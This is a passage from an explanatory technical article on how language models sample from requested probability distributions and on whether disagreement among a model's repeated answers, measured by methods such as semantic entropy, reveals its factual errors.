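This is 0.554 for 10 digits and 0.5006 for 30, although every digit is heavily biased. Misaki and Akiba similarly found that the randomness improved when the model reasoned at greater length. But the calculation assumes that the digits are independent. If the model nearly always writes the same string, making the string longer adds little randomness.

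In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that many step-by-step methods still depend on the model picking a random number. When they asked a model for a random integer from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao et al., 2025) adapts rejection sampling, in which a sampler proposes values from a simple distribution and discards some of them. To simulate a coin with a 70% chance of heads, a program can toss a fair coin, accept every head and accept tails with probability 3/7. Heads then make up 70% of the accepted tosses. In the paper's version, the prompt describes the procedure in words, and the language model accepts or rejects each proposed value.

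This can make an error smaller. If the model accepts tails half the time instead of 3/7 of the time, its acceptance probability is off by 7 percentage points, but the share of heads is off by only 3. However, the model still has to decide at random whether to accept tails. A model that always takes the more likely option would reject tails every time and end up with 100% heads.

### Training the model to draw

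Arabi and colleagues tried to use reinforcement learning to correct the model's probabilities directly. No single draw is right or wrong, so the reward has to depend on how often the model gives each answer. But giving every answer in a group the same reward, based on how well the group matches the target, doesn't work with the standard algorithm they used. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the result is always zero and the model learns nothing.

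They therefore reward each answer separately, by

$$A_i = 2\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the requested probability of answer $x_i$ and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers in the group. Suppose the request is for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but 95% of the others are A. Another A then gets −0.5 and a B gets 0.5. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the subtraction, this reward pushes the model's probabilities towards the requested ones on average. The subtraction adds only a small bias when groups are large.

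They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 distributions and tested it on 100 from families that were not in the training data. They measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would have. The table also shows scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions:

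| Method | Sampling error | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each distribution | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training made the model match the training distributions more closely than reinforcement learning did, but it damaged the model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's performance on unfamiliar distributions without this damage, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a set of answers.

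But an error of 0.376 is still large. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is about eight times the true value. Larger models might learn the skill better. For now, developers who need accurate draws would do better to give the model a random-number tool and state the required probabilities.

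## Whether disagreement among a language model's answers tracks its errors

Most language models draw each token at random from their own probabilities, so a user who asks the same question ten times may get several different answers. Many developers treat this variation as a measure of confidence. If the answers agree, the system shows the answer to the user. Otherwise it searches for evidence, passes the question to a person or declines to answer. This method works only if a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones.

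### From repeated answers to a score

The simplest score is majority agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932 six times, 1923 three times and 1937 once. The agreement is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the other four answers were all 1923, because the score doesn't depend on how those answers are split.

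Counting matches is easy for dates and multiple-choice letters, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. The program asks the model the same question several times, often ten, and changes only the random seed.
2. A second language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
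3. The program estimates the probability $p_k$ of each group. The simpler, "discrete" version uses the share of answers in the group, and the standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to those texts.
4. The program computes the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

For the bridge, the groups contain 6, 3 and 1 answers, so the discrete version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

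The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms (0.90 nats is 1.30 bits). Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning give 0. The formula doesn't account for whether answers are correct, so ten identical wrong answers also give 0.

### The original test

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They gave six chat and instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, five sets of questions about subjects such as trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

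Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer, so grouping by meaning made a large difference. Asking the model whether its answer was true, after showing it its other answers, scored 0.698. A trained probe, which predicts from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right, scored 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

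The program can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated a television service's launch to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in the others, the program put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They excluded from this category errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the study, Farquhar warned that the method "won't catch" consistent mistakes. But the test counted every kind of mistake, so the score of 0.790 suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary.

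### One set of weights gives one distribution

A language model's repeated answers all come from a single setting of its weights, although they can look like samples from a Bayesian posterior. The posterior predictive averages over many settings.

Suppose two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but on some question the first gives answer A a probability of 0.99 and the second gives answer B a probability of 0.99. If a company happened to train the first and sampled ten answers, all ten would be identical about 90% of the time. The entropy of that model's distribution is only 0.06 nats. Averaging the distributions from the two settings gives each answer a probability of one half, and the entropy rises to 0.69 nats. Sampling more answers from the first model would not reveal this difference.

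*Semantic Energy* (2025) goes further and argues that semantic entropy reflects only the randomness of generation (aleatoric uncertainty) and misses lack of knowledge. This claim is too strong, because training on the log score can teach a network to spread its probabilities when it has little evidence, as in the earlier coin example. A language model may likewise spread its probabilities over many birth dates for an obscure person. The variation in its answers then reflects lack of knowledge, but only to the extent that training produced a suitable distribution. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy depends only on that distribution. Lowering the sampling temperature therefore reduces semantic entropy without adding knowledge.

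A model's answers can also vary because a question has several correct answers. If a user asks for a prime number below 10 and a model answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, the semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, higher than for the bridge, although every answer is correct. Grouping by meaning removes differences in wording but not differences between valid answers. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish confidence, the probability that a specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread over all possible answers. For a request such as "What book should I read next?", they want a model to spread its probability over many good replies.

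Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested biographies written by GPT-4, because a regenerated sentence might describe a person's family one time and their profession the next. Instead of regenerating sentences, they split each biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled answers to those questions.

### Comparisons with stated confidence and trained probes

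In *OpenHalDet*, a larger comparison from 2026, semantic entropy did much less well. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets. The table shows the average AUROC for some of these methods on the eight question-answering datasets:

| Method | Extra answers needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
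| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Whether other answers contradict the main one | 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities of the main answer | 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

For all four models, the token probabilities of a single answer identified errors better than either method that needed five additional answers. The trained probe did best, but it learned from labelled examples in the same dataset as the test questions, whereas the other methods in the table used no labels. Using five samples instead of ten may also have lowered semantic entropy's score.

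The weak results for stated confidence may not apply to larger models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among three extra answers on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement scored 0.765 and 0.790. These results are in the same direction as the 2023 results for GPT-4, but DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight. Agreement among three extra answers can also take only four values, so many questions get the same score.

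The order was different in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 harder, graduate-level science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether the majority answer was right, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but the margins of error were wide enough that either could be better. The best signal therefore seems to depend on the model and the questions, and neither small study can settle this for current models.

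### Errors that every sample repeats

In the trivia test, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its false answers on one dataset. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are unsure.

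Ding also ran a much larger test of agreement, using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The students asked each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was always positive but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

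Agreement was least informative for the largest model. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement on 62% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was therefore more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, though the two were about equally accurate overall. Similarly, in a smaller check on Claude models, Opus 4.7 was more consistent but slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.6. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, which would inflate these error rates.

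Reordering the options revealed uncertainty that repeating the question did not show. GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content under all three orders for only 35% of the 48 questions tested. Some of the agreement among repeated answers therefore came from the model preferring certain positions in the list. Developers can vary the order or wording as well as the seed, but this won't expose an error the model makes in every version of the question.

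Asking a different company's model is not a fully independent check either. On 46 of the questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Given how often each model chose each option, they would have matched on about five by chance.

Training a model to follow instructions may be one cause of repeated errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models 22,267 factual questions, using two versions of each model, a base version trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions. They counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many as the base versions. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Chat formatting explained part of the increase, but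 in a further test of three model families, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors when both versions received the same plain prompts.

The researchers then sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong. In 68.4% of cases, the model repeated the same false answer all ten times. They report an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones, which is hardly better than guessing. But semantic entropy scored about 0.79 in the 2024 study, whose models were also tuned. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues compare detectors only on answers with a probability of at least 0.95. If the 0.51 also comes from that group, it shows only that semantic entropy cannot separate right from wrong among a tuned model's most confident answers.

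### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Training a model to report its confidence might solve this problem, since the training data can include questions that the model consistently gets wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

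They compared these predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are. With $M$ options and an entropy of $H$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score that follows consistency would therefore be the same in both cases.

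Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. On medical topics absent from training, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). These predictions were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

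In arithmetic, however, the predictions tracked accuracy (correlation 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84), because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. On science or medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' predictions again tracked consistency more closely. Across individual questions, too, predictions were closer to accuracy when the question resembled the training data and closer to consistency when it was less familiar.

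The likely explanation is that a model can learn from examples that it tends to fail on a certain kind of question, even if it always picks the same option. That knowledge helps little in a new subject, whereas how concentrated the model's probabilities are can serve as an imperfect proxy for accuracy on any question. Training a model to state its confidence may therefore correct confident errors in the subjects the training covers but not in others.

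Yax and colleagues suggest that some of these errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a model may store false claims from its training texts as firmly as true ones, with the same internal signal for both. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results. It separates errors that rewording a question can fix from those that persist under every wording, and finds that signals from a model's internal activity detect the persistent errors best and verbal signals worst. These findings are compatible if internal signals help a detector recognise familiar kinds of mistake. Yax and colleagues also tested only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models that check their work may learn something more general.

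### Where agreement is still useful

Disagreement among a model's answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a question has only one correct answer, the chance that a sampled answer is correct can't exceed the probability of the most common answer, so a model whose most common answer has a probability of 0.3 is right at most 30% of the time on that question. If the model always gives the same answer, its accuracy on the question could be either 100% or zero. The most common answer may still be right when agreement is low, because the wrong answers may be spread over many alternatives.

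Agreement tends to be more informative when there are many possible answers, because random guesses are then less likely to match. Two random guesses match a quarter of the time with four options, but only once in a thousand times with the 1,000 possible answers in AIME, a mathematics competition. In Ding's tests, agreement had correlations with correctness of 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on the multiple-choice questions. In *OpenHalDet*, a simple measure of word overlap between answers scored 0.82 for Qwen3 14B on school mathematics, compared with 0.77 for the trained probe. For Qwen3 8B, the probe scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.70.

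Agreement also needs no labelled examples, so it is attractive in a new subject where a trained probe may fail. Yax and colleagues' results support this use, since consistency was the signal that transferred between subjects.

Developers can also base the amount of computation they use on agreement. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. This reduced the average number of answers per question from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate, which was about 60%. But sending questions with low agreement to the larger GPT-4.1 achieved at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question.

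### How many answers are enough

A few sampled answers can reveal a large disagreement but often miss a small one. If an alternative answer has a probability of 0.1, five draws miss it 59% of the time, ten miss it 35% and 50 miss it 0.5%. Failing to sample an answer also makes the estimated entropy too low. When the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats, but the discrete estimate, which is calculated from the frequencies of the sampled answers, averages 0.67 with five draws and 0.78 with ten.

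The 2024 study used ten answers. Generating that many takes little compute for a short factual question but a lot if each answer follows thousands of tokens of reasoning. Some systems already generate several solutions to choose a better one. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) calculates an entropy from these samples, so the estimate needs no further calls to the model.

Finding where uncertainty arises in a chain of reasoning takes far more sampling, often millions of tokens for a single chain. Researchers stop the chain at each token and let the model write many new endings from that point. The share of endings that reach each answer shows how the likely outcome changes as the reasoning proceeds. If the share reaching answer B jumps from 30% to 90% at one token, for instance, that token largely settled the answer.

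In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied how to reduce this computation. They collected about 1.8 billion tokens from two 8-billion-weight models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of endings per position, the shares changed smoothly except at a few "forking points", where they jumped. Most of the fluctuation in smaller samples was therefore sampling noise. This noise fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of endings, as expected for independent draws.

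Their method looks for the forking points, then pools results from neighbouring positions between them. When the researchers sampled at every fourth token in the Llama model, pooling made 5 endings per position about as informative as 25, and 30 about as informative as 100. They estimate that pooling reduces the sampling needed by roughly a factor of four if the analysis must also locate the forks accurately.

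Around the largest forks, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw data. On the questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time, so Bigelow and colleagues recommend using only the central estimates. Their tests did not cover larger models or open-ended answers. The method only makes it more efficient to measure a model's distribution of answers, so a false answer that appears in every ending would still look certain.
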